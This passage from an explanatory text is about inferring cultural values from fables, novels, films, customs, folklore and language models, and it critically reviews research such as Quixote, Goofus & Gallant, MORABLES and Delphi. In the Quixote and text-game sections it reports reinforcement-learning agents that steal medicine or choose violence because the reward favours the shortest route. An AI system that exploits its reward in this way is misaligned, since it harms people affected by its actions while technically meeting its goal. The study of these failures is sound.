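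If the rates differ, the home should correct each text with its own rates. It could also use the estimate from the sample directly, which has a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points. Reading 1,000 randomly chosen sentences without the tool would give a margin of about 1.5 points, so a tool this weak saves hardly any reading when the goal is to measure how common a value is. It is more useful for finding passages worth reading, because 42% of the sentences it marks are true cases, compared with 6.7% of all sentences in the book.

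## Interpreting stories and films

In the care home's 1956 novel, Mrs Hale, the landlady of the boarding house, walks into her lodgers' rooms without knocking. One day she reads a letter on a lodger's table. He moves out, the others follow, and on the last page she sits alone, listening for footsteps on the stairs. The book never mentions privacy, but readers can infer that it matters because the plot connects her habit with her loneliness.

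Suppose the novel had a leaking gas fire instead of the letter. Mrs Hale walks in without knocking, finds the lodger unconscious and drags him into the corridor, and the whole house is grateful. The sentences about her earlier intrusions could stay the same, but the novel would now present entering without knocking as a good thing. Software that labels each sentence separately would give those sentences the same labels in both versions.

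Readers can also agree on what happens in a story but draw different lessons from it. In Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper, a hardworking ant refuses to share his food with a hungry grasshopper. Wu and Piper (2026) point out in *Lessons Without Borders?* that one reader may conclude that hard work pays off, and another that those who have plenty should share. These readers disagree about whether the ant was right to refuse.

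### Signs of endorsement

A story doesn't always endorse the conduct of the character who ends up better off, although readers often use that outcome to tell endorsement from depiction. *MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) pairs several hundred fables with their morals, including Aesop's fable of the wolf and the crane. A wolf with a bone stuck in his throat promises a reward to anyone who removes it. The crane pulls it out with her beak, and the wolf tells her that getting her head back unharmed is reward enough. He has cheated her and got everything he wanted, yet the moral is "Expect no reward for serving the wicked."

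Outcomes in tragedies are misleading in the same way. Sophocles' Antigone dies because she buried her brother against the king's orders, but few people take the play to mean that she should have left him unburied. Rules from outside the story may also dictate an outcome, as when Hollywood's Production Code required films to punish gangsters.

Blame is another sign of what an author values, as long as the characters doing the blaming are trustworthy. In Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a jury convicts Tom Robinson, a black man, of a rape he did not commit, and much of the town approves. Anyone who counted the characters condemning him would attribute the town's racism to Lee, who was attacking it. Readers avoid this mistake because they have learned to trust Robinson's lawyer over the jury. But deciding which character to trust requires interpreting the story, so blame alone can't show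 what the author values.

A narrator may state an opinion when the author means the opposite. The narrator of Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal* calmly recommends that poor Irish families sell their babies as food. Swift was using irony to attack indifference to Irish poverty. Huckleberry Finn is a sincere but unreliable narrator. He believes he will go to hell for helping Jim escape from slavery, but Mark Twain expects readers to see that Huck is doing right. Huck's guilt is evidence of what Twain thought a town with slaves would teach a boy. A passage can therefore reflect both the values of the community in the story and the author's different values, and an analyst should record them separately.

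When these signs conflict, evidence from outside the work may help. If reviewers in 1956 had described Mrs Hale as a kind woman with ungrateful lodgers, present-day readers might see the lesson about privacy more readily than the original ones did.

### Learning an errand from stories

Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, computer scientists at Georgia Tech, avoided most of these difficulties by using very simple stories. In *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* (2016), they proposed that an AI that understands stories could learn a culture's tacit values. Riedl's reasoning, as he explained on the radio programme Science Friday, was that storytellers can hardly avoid giving their protagonists the values they cherish.

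The Quixote system starts with many people's descriptions of the same errand, such as fetching medicine. Some writers skip steps, and others use different words for the same thing. Software groups sentences with similar meanings, so that "she paid the chemist" and "he handed over the money" count as one event. It discards sentences that fit no group.

The software then compares the events in pairs to build a plot graph. In *Towards Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016), the graph records which events must come before others, which never occur in the same story, and which are optional. For example, withdrawing money comes before buying medicine, and a patient can't both get a prescription from a doctor and fail to get it.

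The software produces a trajectory tree from the graph. Each path from the root to the end of a branch is one acceptable way to run the errand. The tree also tracks the program's progress. Otherwise, a program rewarded for entering the bank could go in and out forever to collect more points.

Next, the events have to be matched to actions the program can take. The program earns a reward each time it completes an event that continues the story. In the pharmacy example, this reward was 10 points multiplied by the share of stories that include the event, and the program lost one point for every other step. It then learned by trial and error to score as highly as possible.

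Harrison and Riedl tested this in a small simulated world with a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. A program rewarded only for bringing home the medicine tends to steal it, because stealing takes the fewest steps. After 200,000 practice rounds, Quixote's program went to the clinic for a prescription, withdrew money, paid for the strong medicine and went home. If it couldn't get a prescription at the clinic or the doctor's office, it bought a weaker medicine that didn't require one.

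### Why the program stopped stealing

The scoring explains this good behaviour. Suppose that buying the medicine appears in 90% of the stories and therefore earns 9 points. The program has to ask for the medicine first, which costs a point, whereas taking it needs no preparation. The result depends on which actions the software has matched to the event "buy the medicine":

| Actions matched to the event | Score for asking and paying | Score for taking | What the program does |
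|---|---|---|---|
| Paying | −1 + 9 = 8 | −1 | Buys |
| None | −1 − 1 = −2 | −1 | Steals |
| Paying and taking | −1 + 9 = 8 | 9 | Steals |

Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl, in *Learning from Stories*, found both of these failures. When they removed the event of withdrawing money, buying the strong medicine or buying the weak medicine, the program stole. When they used word similarity to match events to actions, buying the strong medicine matched both purchasing it and simply picking it up, and the program stole unless the reward for purchasing was high enough to make up for the extra step. Giving less reward for doubtful matches can solve this. If picking up the medicine earned only 80% of the 9 points, it would score 7.2, and buying would again score higher.

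In the first row, the program loses one point for stealing, the same as for walking across the street. It avoids stealing only because buying earns more, so it doesn't learn that stealing is wrong.

The pharmacy test also left out the hardest part of the method. Instead of collecting stories, Harrison and Riedl drew the plot graph by hand, and they matched its events to actions by hand too. The graph produced 213 stories and a tree with 827 nodes. The test showed that a good description of an errand can keep a program from stealing, but not that a program can learn such a description from what people write.

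Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl then asked 83 people to watch replays in pairs and say which program behaved more like a human, but did not ask which behaviour was right. In 108 comparisons with the program rewarded only for bringing home the medicine, viewers chose Quixote's program 74 times and the other program 20 times, and rated them equal 14 times. In 91 comparisons with a program copied from human players, they chose Quixote's 14 times and the copy 42 times. The answers were somewhat unreliable. When the first examination succeeded, Quixote's program and the copy did exactly the same things, yet 12 of 33 viewers found one more humanlike.

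### When the story is a robbery

For a later test, described in another paper, *Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl (2016) did collect stories about a bank robbery from people online. They wanted a robber, a bank teller and the police in a simulated world to act out the robbery as people would expect.

This is a reasonable aim for a video game, but it shows a weakness in using the method to learn values. The software rewards any event that continues the story, including the robber taking the money. It can't distinguish between events people described because they approve of them and events they described because robberies usually go that way. This distinction didn't matter in the pharmacy test because Harrison and Riedl had already chosen an errand that decent people run.

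A Georgia Tech announcement (2016) described Quixote as rewarding a robot for acting like the protagonist rather than the antagonist. This approach works only if someone has identified the protagonist and the protagonist behaves well. The Christian Science Monitor, in *Worried about amoral robots?*, noted that heroes sometimes do the right thing by breaking the rules, and that Quixote worked best on tasks very similar to its stories.

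The settings for matching events to actions also had a large effect. Raising the similarity threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 reduced the number of possible plots in the robbery collection from 2,936 to three. An analyst who reported what the stories had in common would have to say which threshold they had used.

Riedl called the technique a primitive first step. In WABE's *Ga. Tech Scientists, Don Quixote Teach Robots Human Values*, he said that AI could not yet truly understand novels and films, and that the stories Quixote used had clear right and wrong answers.

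### A comic strip with the answers supplied

*Goofus & Gallant* is an American comic strip that teaches children how to behave. Goofus misbehaves and Gallant behaves well, so the character's name shows whether the publisher approves of an act. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) used the strip to train classifiers to detect whether a described behaviour is normative, meaning that it conforms to what a society expects.

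The best classifier correctly classified up to 90% of the descriptions from the comic. It also scored 83% and 85% on two other collections of text without further training. In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) then used the classifier to guide programs in three text-based games. They call it a normative prior because it favours acceptable behaviour before the program has learned anything about its task.

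In one design, the classifier receives a short description of each action the program could take at each step. The program then becomes more likely to take an action if the classifier rates that action as more likely to be normative than not.

In one game, a superhero has to stop a bank robbery. Beating up an informant and shooting the robber is quicker than asking questions and persuading the robber to surrender. A program rewarded only for success learned to favour violence. Two simpler designs that used the classifier to adjust the rewards almost always took the peaceful route. The more complex design, which used it to adjust the choices, also favoured the peaceful route, but less consistently.

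Another game has a clerk who stamps forms in a post office and loses points by stopping to help customers. The clerk hardly ever helped under the two simpler designs. It helped much more often under the third, but scored only about 40% of the highest score observed for the task. A designer still has to decide how much work the clerk should leave undone to help people. The comic strip contains no answer, because Gallant seldom has to give up much to be polite.

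The classifier was also sensitive to wording. Al Nahian and colleagues asked 50 people to describe the actions in the games and used three descriptions of each. In the superhero game, the program chose peaceful actions far more often than violent ones with two of the three sets of descriptions. With the third, the classifier gave some actions the opposite label to the correct one, and the program acted both peacefully and violently.

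Some of the classifier's average scores are strange. It was more confident that shooting the robbers was normative than that it wasn't (0.324 against 0.289), but less confident that walking south was normative than that it wasn't (0.279 against 0.365). People had sometimes added charged words to descriptions of ordinary movement, which may explain part of this. Someone who used the classifier to find out what a community disapproves of would get some results that depend on phrasing.

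A successor to this work, *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (2025), collects the strip's pictures as well as its words. Its text-only version contains 1,387 texts. The researchers replaced the boys' names with pronouns, since a classifier could otherwise get every answer right by looking for "Goofus".

Both projects are more useful for learning norms than for identifying values. The label shows that Goofus behaved badly, but not whether the problem was selfishness, dishonesty or disrespect. Al Nahian and colleagues note that Gallant is a model child by the standards of Western society at the time the strips appeared. A care home could use the comic as evidence of what some American adults taught children, but it would need other evidence that its residents learned the same manners.

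### Matching fables to morals

Today's language models can read far more complicated stories than Quixote could, and nobody has to label the good and bad characters for them. Marcuzzo and colleagues tested whether models could pick the right moral for a story from five options, using 709 fables and short stories, mostly from the Western tradition.

The wrong option a model picks shows what kind of shortcut it has taken. One was the moral of another fable with similar characters. Another was also a moral from a different fable, with this fable's character traits added. GPT-4o wrote the remaining two, one from the characters' traits alone and the other from roughly the first tenth of the story.

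Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct moral in 84.8% of cases, GPT-4o in 84.0%, and the weakest model, Mistral 7B, in 28.4%. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current models. Nearly every model's most common mistake was to choose a moral based on the story's opening. The plot can later reverse the opening, as when the wolf breaks his promise to the crane.

When Marcuzzo and colleagues asked models to judge each moral separately as true or false, the models often accepted wrong ones. GPT-4o accepted 91.6% of the correct morals, but only 51.8% of the morals it accepted were correct. With four wrong morals for every right one, it accepted almost one wrong moral per fable. Its overall accuracy was 81.3%, but a program that always answered "false" would have scored 80%.

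In another version, "none of the other options" replaced the correct moral. GPT-4o chose this option in only 30.1% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 17.3%. About a fifth of the morals that GPT-4o wrongly chose, and 38% of those that Claude wrongly chose, were ones the same model had rejected in the true-or-false test. An analyst who gives a model a fixed list of possible lessons should therefore expect it to pick one even when none fits.

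The models may also have memorised the answers, because they had probably read many of these fables with their morals. Marcuzzo and colleagues changed the stories to see whether the scores would fall. Swapping the characters for similar ones lowered GPT-4o's score only from 84.0% to 82.2%. Adding empty statements such as "It is what it is" to the beginning and end, and matching morals to the answer options, lowered it to 75.7%. All the changes together lowered it to 71.7%.

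Marcuzzo and colleagues suggest that the drop may indicate memorisation, but the evidence is mixed. A model that recognised a fable by its wolf and crane should have had trouble when the animals changed, but GPT-4o had very little. The empty statements could distract a model whether or not it had seen the fable before. The researchers acknowledge that newly written stories would be a better test, since no model could have seen them.

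The researchers also replaced morals that reflected outdated values. This makes the test fairer to present-day readers, but it removes some of the best evidence of how earlier values differed from ours.

### Fourteen novels in fourteen languages

A fable usually has one traditional moral, so MORABLES can't show how much readers' interpretations differ. Wu and Piper studied these differences using Wikipedia plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country. They used machine translation to produce each summary in all 14 languages. Three people then wrote a moral for each story in each language, for a total of 588 morals.

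Software scored how similar two morals were in meaning, up to a maximum of 1. Morals for the same story averaged 0.42 when the people writing them used different languages, and 0.011 higher when they used the same language. If language made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about one in 18 such studies (*p* = 0.054).

That just misses the usual standard for statistical significance, which is once in 20. Wu and Piper call the difference small but potentially meaningful. It is compatible with a slight cultural effect or none, and it can't support a claim about how readers in any particular country differ from others. Even if the effect is real, knowing someone's language barely helps to predict the lesson they will draw. The care home shouldn't use language to guess how the three residents from Polish-speaking families would judge Mrs Hale.

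The method could also have hidden larger differences. Wu and Piper used each reader's fluency and registered location as proxies for culture, and had only three readers for each version of a story. They haven't checked with people whether their similarity scores capture what matters about these morals. In MORABLES, annotators rated how well morals written by language models fitted the fables, and a different automatic similarity measure correlated only weakly with their ratings, at 0.28 to 0.35.

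Machine translation may have blurred ideas specific to one culture or added differences of its own. Wu and Piper found no significant effect when they compared readers of original and translated summaries. But each summary had one original version, and each version had three morals, so the originals provided only 42 pairs.

The use of summaries is a bigger limitation for studying what a story endorses. A summary of *Huckleberry Finn* can include Huck helping Jim escape, but it loses most of Huck's voice, and therefore the contrast between what he believes and what Twain wants readers to see. If people from different cultures respond differently to a narrator's tone, a study that uses summaries would probably not detect the difference.

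Wu and Piper also had language models write morals, asking them to answer as a native speaker from the relevant country. On average, the morals from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were more similar to each person's moral than people's morals were to one another. A model can achieve this without special insight by giving an answer in the middle of the range. If three readers' morals are at 0, 4 and 8 on a line, the average distance between two of them is 5.3. A model whose moral is always at 4 is on average only 2.7 from each reader's, although it doesn't represent the readers at 0 and 8.

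The morals the models drew from stories varied less between languages than those people drew (*p* < 0.001). For one story, GPT-4o used the word "justice" in 12 of the 14 languages. The models' morals also emphasised widely shared values, such as security and benevolence, over rarer ones, such as power and hedonism. Language models assigned these value labels, so the labels are better for comparing the two sets of morals than for measuring either one.

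In a survey with more than 2,100 choices between pairs of morals, readers nevertheless preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones, including those by people from their own country. Asking residents whether they like a model's interpretation of a story is therefore a poor way to find out whether it represents how their community would have understood the story.

### Scripts, pictures and sound

Films are harder to analyse than novels because much of their meaning isn't in words. The simplest approach is to use the script. In 2020, Frederic Hopp, Jacob Fisher and René Weber analysed moral conflict in 894 film scripts containing 82,195 scenes. They treated each film as a network of characters whose relationships change from scene to scene, and found that changes in the links between groups could help identify scenes of moral conflict.

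This helps a researcher who can't study 894 films closely choose what to watch. They can start with the scenes where important characters clash, since a clash may force the characters to put one value above another. But finding the conflict doesn't show which side the film presents as right. That may depend on how the conflict ends and on everything the director added to the script.

A script can leave out much of what shapes a viewer's impression of a character. Suppose Mrs Hale walks in on a lodger, and the script says only "She opens the door. He looks up." If the director films from behind her, adds gentle music and has the actor smile, she seems motherly. If the camera is beside the bed, the room is silent and the lodger hides something under the blanket, she seems like an intruder. If the script also included a polite "Good evening", the actor's tone of voice could turn it into a threat.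 An analyst with only the script couldn't tell which version was filmed. The script may also include scenes that the director later cut.

In 2025, Alina Starovolsky-Shitrit, Oren Tsur and colleagues studied the values in several hundred TikTok clips by influencers popular with children and teenagers. They labelled the clips with Schwartz's values and recorded whether each clip expressed or contradicted a value. They then compared a model that identified the values directly from the video with a two-step method, in which one model turned the video into a detailed written script and a second model identified the values from the script.

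The method with the written script worked better. Pictures and sound may still matter, because the model wrote the script from the finished video and could include gestures and surroundings that a screenplay would leave to the director. The script also lets people check the result. If the software labels Mrs Hale's visit as expressing benevolence, a viewer can read the script's description of her face and the music, then watch the scene to check whether it is accurate.

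## Interpreting customs, folklore and proverbs

Suppose the three residents from Polish-speaking families lay an extra place at the table every Christmas Eve, as many Polish families do. People often say the place is for an unexpected guest, but only Irena lays it because she cares about the guest. Marek does it because the other two expect him to, and Zofia because she would have to rearrange the whole table if she stopped. A carer who relied on the usual explanation might write down "hospitality" for all three, which would be right only for Irena.

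### Three reasons for one custom

People can lose much more than Zofia by abandoning a custom. In a village where guests give money at weddings, a couple may have given money at forty weddings and can only get it back by holding a large one themselves. An observer who saw a large wedding there every month might conclude that the villagers loved feasts, even if couples held them mainly to get their money back.

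To apply Bicchieri's account of social norms to Marek, the carer can ask whether he would still lay the place if he didn't expect the others to do so and to want him to. If he would, the custom isn't a social norm for him, but he may still be keeping it only to avoid the cost of stopping. We therefore need to ask about that cost too:

| | If the others stopped and nobody minded | If stopping also took no effort | Likely reason |
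|---|---|---|---|
| Irena | Continues | Continues | She values hospitality |
| Marek | Stops | Stops | Social norm |
| Zofia | Continues | Stops | Cost |

Irena could still be acting out of habit, so the carer should ask what the empty place means to her.

Customary international law similarly requires that states act from a sense of obligation, which lawyers call *opinio juris*. In 1969, the International Court of Justice considered whether West Germany was bound by a method of dividing the seabed. Several states had used the method, but the court found no proof that they had felt obliged to. It noted that states follow many rules of ceremony almost without exception, out of courtesy, convenience or tradition.

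Excuses can reveal a sense of obligation. In a 1986 case, the court reasoned that a state which breaks a rule but claims an exception confirms the rule. Similarly, if Marek apologises for forgetting the plate, he probably thinks he ought to have laid it.

However, the legal test is for obligations, which people may dislike. A lawyer would count Marek's plate as evidence of a rule and might discount Irena's if she lays it purely out of affection, but Irena's is better evidence for someone studying hospitality.

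### What Saudi husbands believed about one another

In early 2018, only 4% of young married men in a Saudi national survey had a wife who worked outside the home. Husbands usually had the final say, so someone who looked only at the custom would probably have concluded that nearly all of them opposed women working outside the home. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, found that most supported it.

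In the main experiment, 500 married men aged 18 to 35 came to a hotel in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30 men from the same area. On average, each man knew about half the others in his session. The men answered anonymously on their phones, and 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. They then guessed how many others in the session had agreed, with a $20 gift card for the closest guess. The average guess was 63%, and 72% of the men guessed too low.

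The researchers showed a random half of the men the true figures for their session. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches Saudi women with jobs. Among the men who had seen the figures, 32% signed their wives up, compared with 23% of the others.

The increase came from men who had not overestimated the others' support. Their rate rose from 21% to 34%, while the rate among men who had overestimated went from 31% to 28%. We would expect this pattern if a false belief had been holding men back. But the second group had only 126 men, and the difference between the two groups' responses could be due to chance.

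Three to five months later, interviewers phoned the men again and obtained 381 usable sets of answers:

| Husband's answer | Not shown the figures | Shown the figures |
|---|---|---|
| His wife had applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| She had been to an interview for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| She was working outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| He would sign her up for driving lessons | 65.3% | 76.4% |
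| His average guess at support among neighbours | 43.9% | 56.6% |

The difference in employment could easily be chance. The other differences are larger, but they rely on what husbands told an interviewer.

Another experiment instead used the records of a Saudi survey company, which offered 291 women a day's work, either phoning people from home or interviewing them in shopping malls for 20% more pay. The company told about half of the women that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. Of the women told this, 33% chose the malls and 27% turned up, compared with 18% and 15% of the others.

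The men might have claimed to support women's work because they thought the researchers wanted to hear it. To check this, the national survey of about 1,500 men included a list experiment. Half the men saw three statements about other labour policies, and the other half saw the same three plus the statement about women's work. Each man reported how many statements he agreed with, but not which ones. If the first group agreed with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.8, for example, about 80% must support the extra statement. The survey's estimate from this method was 80%, close to the 82% who agreed when asked directly.

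An observer could therefore have reached very different conclusions about the same men:

| Evidence from the national survey | Result |
|---|---|
| Men whose wives worked outside the home | 4% |
| Men's average guess at other men's support | About 57% |
| Men's own support, asked directly | 82% |
| Men's own support, from the list experiment | 80% |

The hotel experiment comes close to applying Bicchieri's test, because it changed what men thought others approved of and then measured what they did. Some men acted differently, so the custom depended partly on a mistaken belief about what their neighbours approved of. But 68% of the men who saw the true figures still took the five dollars. They may have had small children or a wife who didn't want a job. They may also have thought that women should be allowed to work but preferred their own wives to stay at home.

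*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* reports that students surveyed at King Saud University in Riyadh also underestimated support for women's work. Questions about how women's work affects the family produced markedly different patterns, which suggests that the choice of question matters.

One sign of a misperceived norm is that people seldom discuss it. In a 2020 survey of 703 married Saudi men, those who very rarely talked about women's work with male friends and relatives underestimated support for it by an average of 40 percentage points, compared with four points among those who talked about it very often. Bursztyn and colleagues caution that the cause may run the other way, since a man who thinks others disapprove has a reason to avoid the subject.

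### Tricksters in 958 societies

Researchers can study the stories told by people who died too long ago to be surveyed. In *Folklore*, Michalopoulos and Xue (2019) used a catalogue that the folklorist Yuri Berezkin compiled from more than 6,000 books and articles. It lists 2,564 motifs, which are images or episodes found in the oral traditions of at least two societies, and shows which of 958 societies have each one. In one motif, found in 115 of these societies, a hero kills a reptile monster that demands human sacrifices.

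To measure how prominent a subject is, Michalopoulos and Xue start with a word such as "king" and find related words in ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge. They then calculate what share of a society's motifs contain at least one of these words. This works for kings and fish but less well for values, because Berezkin described what happens in the stories without interpreting it, and words like "honesty" rarely appear.

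To measure trust, the researchers paid people online to read the 281 motifs that mention cheating or trickery. About 15 people read each motif and judged whether the trickster got away with it. A society's score is the share of all its motifs in which a trickster fails or is punished, minus the share in which one gets away with it. For example, a society with 100 motifs scores −5% if tricksters fail or are punished in three and get away with it in eight. The average country scores −2.5%.

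The catalogue passes several checks against known facts. Societies within 100 kilometres of an earthquake zone have almost twice the average share of earthquake motifs. The researchers also compared the catalogue with the anthropologist George Peter Murdock's Ethnographic Atlas, a widely used table of customs and institutions. In societies that live mainly by fishing, a median of 5% of motifs mention fish, compared with 2.3% in societies that don't fish.

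These checks show that stories reflect people's surroundings and work, but not that they reflect values. To test this, Michalopoulos and Xue used present-day surveys. People tend to be more trusting in countries whose stories punish tricksters more often, and the scores account for about a fifth of the differences in trust between countries. The pattern also appears among 6,554 children of immigrants in Europe, even when the researchers compare people living in the same country. However, parents pass on much more than folktales, and the study has no record of which stories these children heard.

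The trickster score could also be interpreted in two ways. Stories in which cheats come to grief might come from a society that rarely tolerates cheating, or from one with so many cheats that children need warning. Michalopoulos and Xue expected the first, and the surveys support it. But since it took surveys to decide between the two, the stories alone would be weak evidence of trust in a society nobody has surveyed. The same uncertainty affects *Market exposure and human morality*, in which Enke used the folklore of 943 groups. He found that trust and universalist moral values were more prominent in the stories of groups that used money and traded with other communities.

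Michalopoulos and Xue also had readers classify how 1,073 motifs portray men and women. Where stories more often show men as dominant and women as submissive or occupied at home, fewer women have or seek paid work today. Differences in the stories account for about 14% of the variation between countries in women's participation in the workforce. The Saudi experiment shows that women's employment can be low even where most men would accept women working, so this result isn't a check on private values. The children of immigrants provide better evidence. Those whose parents came from countries with more male-dominated stories were somewhat more likely to agree that men should have priority when jobs are scarce.

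The catalogue leaves out any motif found in only one society, although such a motif may be the best evidence of what sets that society apart. It also records only whether a motif is present, so a widely told tale counts the same as one that a collector heard once. The median society has 62 motifs, but the Yeyi of Botswana have only one. If adding one or two stories changes a society's score a lot, that suggests it has too few recorded stories to support a conclusion.

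### Approval in 60 societies

Ethnographies, the accounts anthropologists write after living among a group, often describe directly what the group approves of. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) used them to test the theory that morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting property.

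The study covered 60 societies from different parts of the world. Each had at least 1,200 pages of reliable material written about it, and an ethnographer had stayed there for more than a year. A search of these records found 3,460 paragraphs about morality. A behaviour counted as approved if the paragraph described it as good, virtuous or a duty, or described its opposite as wrong.

Of the 962 judgements they found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia. An ethnographer reported that they admired open theft because it showed the thief wasn't afraid of others. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk recorded approval of respecting property.

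The result is good evidence that these seven concerns are widespread, but the figure of 961 out of 962 overstates its strength. The phrase "property rights" or "family loyalty" alone counted as approval, even though the ethnographer may have chosen it. The theory also allows cooperation to be bad when it damages larger cooperation, as when thieves loyally help one another rob a bank, which makes exceptions easier to explain away. Curry and colleagues interpret the Chuuk case as respect for property giving way to respect for displays of dominance.

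Another limitation is that the researchers found evidence for an average of only 4.4 of the seven behaviours per society, so more than a third of cases had no judgement either way. Agreement between readers was moderate overall (kappa = 0.58) but low for fairness (0.14), mainly because one reader had counted sharing in general as fairness. The readers then discussed their differences until they agreed.

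The study could not discover values outside its list of seven. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* objects that the theory neglects disgust, which the principle of purity in Moral Foundations Theory covers. The study also didn't measure which values take priority. Two societies may both approve of helping family and helping the group but make opposite choices when a cousin steals from the village. The 18 passages that describe conflicts between the seven values, half of them between family and group, are therefore more useful for estimating a value system than hundreds of passages that approve of one value.

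Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the work to 256 societies by using software to search for words associated with each of the seven behaviours. They again found most of the seven in most societies, with minor variations between regions and ways of making a living. The software's results agreed with the earlier hand-coding well enough that they considered the method validated. Software makes it practical to cover more societies, but it counts words chosen by the ethnographers. If an ethnographer writes "theft" where the people described would say "borrowing", reading more pages by the same ethnographer won't correct the mistake.

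### Proverbs that disagree

"Many hands make light work" and "too many cooks spoil the broth" are common English proverbs. An analyst who counted the proverbs in a dictionary could conclude that English speakers value both working together and working without interference. Both may be true, but the count doesn't show which value matters more or when.

People choose proverbs to suit an occasion. A resident may say "an Englishman's home is his castle" when a carer opens her door, and "a trouble shared is a trouble halved" when her neighbour is crying. A saying can also be a joke or a polite way to end an argument. The carer should therefore record who used the proverb, to whom and about what.

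Contradictory proverbs are still useful for value identification because they point to choices that people keep facing. A pair that disagrees about privacy and company, for example, suggests asking residents about both. For value estimation, we would also need to know which proverb people use when the two values conflict, and whether they then act on it. An analyst can tell that contradictory proverbs are affecting an estimate when a collection scores high for two opposing values and the scores depend on which proverbs the editor included.

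### Traditions younger than they look

Many Scots wear a tartan they associate with their clan. Historians trace most of these associations to the nineteenth century, when cloth manufacturers and enthusiasts for the Highlands matched patterns to clan names. Eric Hobsbawm and Terence Ranger's 1983 book *The Invention of Tradition* made such cases famous. An analyst who used clan tartans to infer what Highlanders valued in 1600 would be studying nineteenth-century tastes.

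There are usually signs that a custom was invented recently. It may be missing from older records that describe similar occasions in detail. The earliest mentions may come from a business, government or society that stood to gain from it, or accounts from distant places may use the same wording. People who keep such a custom can still be sincere. A man who wears his clan's tartan to his daughter's wedding may care deeply about family, and his reasons are evidence of his own values however old the pattern is.

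Stories can mislead in the opposite direction. Michalopoulos and Xue cite research that dates *Beauty and the Beast* and *Rumpelstiltskin* to between 2,500 and 6,000 years ago. A collector who heard either tale in 1904 would have learned that people still told it, but they may have told it for the plot, without sharing the values of those who first told it.

### Records made by outsiders

The earliest source for the median society in Berezkin's catalogue dates from 1904. Many early collectors were missionaries or curious intellectuals, and people may not have told a missionary stories they thought would shock him. The folklorist Mary Ellen Brown has warned that collectors' biases and their choice of whom to listen to also affect how women appear in the record.

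Michalopoulos and Xue try to reduce such distortions by comparing societies within the same country and adjusting for the number of publications and the date of the earliest one. These adjustments help when collectors wrote more about some societies than others, but they can't restore stories that collectors never heard because women told them only to one another.

The bias is easiest to see when two outsiders describe the same place. The anthropologist Robert Redfield studied the Mexican village of Tepoztlán in the 1920s and described a largely harmonious community. Oscar Lewis worked there in the 1940s and found quarrels, fear and distrust. The village had changed in the meantime, but Redfield thought their questions also differed, since he had asked what the villagers enjoyed and Lewis had asked what they suffered from. A researcher with only one of the books could not directly see how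 much its author's question had influenced the answer.

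## Asking a language model what a culture values

The care home has found no book, film or record from the Polish-speaking families in its residents' home town. A carer could instead ask a chatbot what such families thought about closed bedroom doors in the 1950s and get a fluent answer within seconds.

Asking a language model what a culture values is reasonable, because the model learns by predicting the next word in far more novels, memoirs, newspapers and websites than any team could read. But if hardly anyone from that culture published anything, the model had little to learn from, and its answer may be based on what it learned about other people.

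### Two stages of training

Training a model to predict the next word produces a base model. The developer then usually trains it further, first on sample answers (instruction tuning) and then on comparisons between better and worse answers (preference optimisation). Both stages influence how the model answers questions about a culture.

In *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026) studied the base version of OpenAI's GPT-3, which had been through little more than the first stage and had learned from text that was over 93% English. Using early access in 2021, they asked it to summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works from different cultures. The summaries presented Australia's firearm policy as a threat to liberty and a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel as a call for immigration control. Summaries of United Nations documents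 preserved the original values better. The researchers chose texts with strong values and noticed the model improving during the tests, so the cases can't show how often such changes happen. They do show that a model's summary of a Polish memoir could contain values that the memoir doesn't.

The second stage can change a model's answers just as much. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained the same base models on sample answers, either from people's conversations with GPT-3.5 or from exercises written by a language model, and tracked the models' stance on topics such as immigration. After training on the conversations, a small Llama 3 model was 38 percentage points more likely to take a neutral stance on immigration, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. After training on the exercises, it was only one point more likely to be neutral but 15 points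 more likely to support immigration. Preference optimisation usually changed the models' stances less, although one method made supportive answers about climate change 27 points more likely.

Instruction tuning can also shift different models in opposite directions. According to *Whose Norms?* (2026), it made Llama more likely to put a person's preference above a cultural norm, but made DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to follow the norm.

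Suppose the carer's chatbot answers that the families valued privacy. It may have learned this from Polish memoirs or from English novels, or its developer may have rewarded answers that respect privacy. The chatbot's own explanation can't show which, because it comes from the same training. Where a developer has published the base model, researchers can compare its answers with the chatbot's. This separates the effects of the base model's training from those of later training, but it can't show whether the base model learned from the right families.

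### Delphi

In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online, a system that gave moral verdicts on acts that visitors typed in. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, who describe Delphi in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), had trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, their collection of 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements of everyday situations. They took the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 finding the patterns in people's morality by collecting their judgements of many particular cases.

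Delphi's verdicts could change with context. It labelled killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. On new examples from the Norm Bank, its accuracy was 92.8%, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, though the gap shrank to ten points when GPT-3's prompt included some examples. The test was lenient, because crowd workers judged only whether each verdict was plausible.

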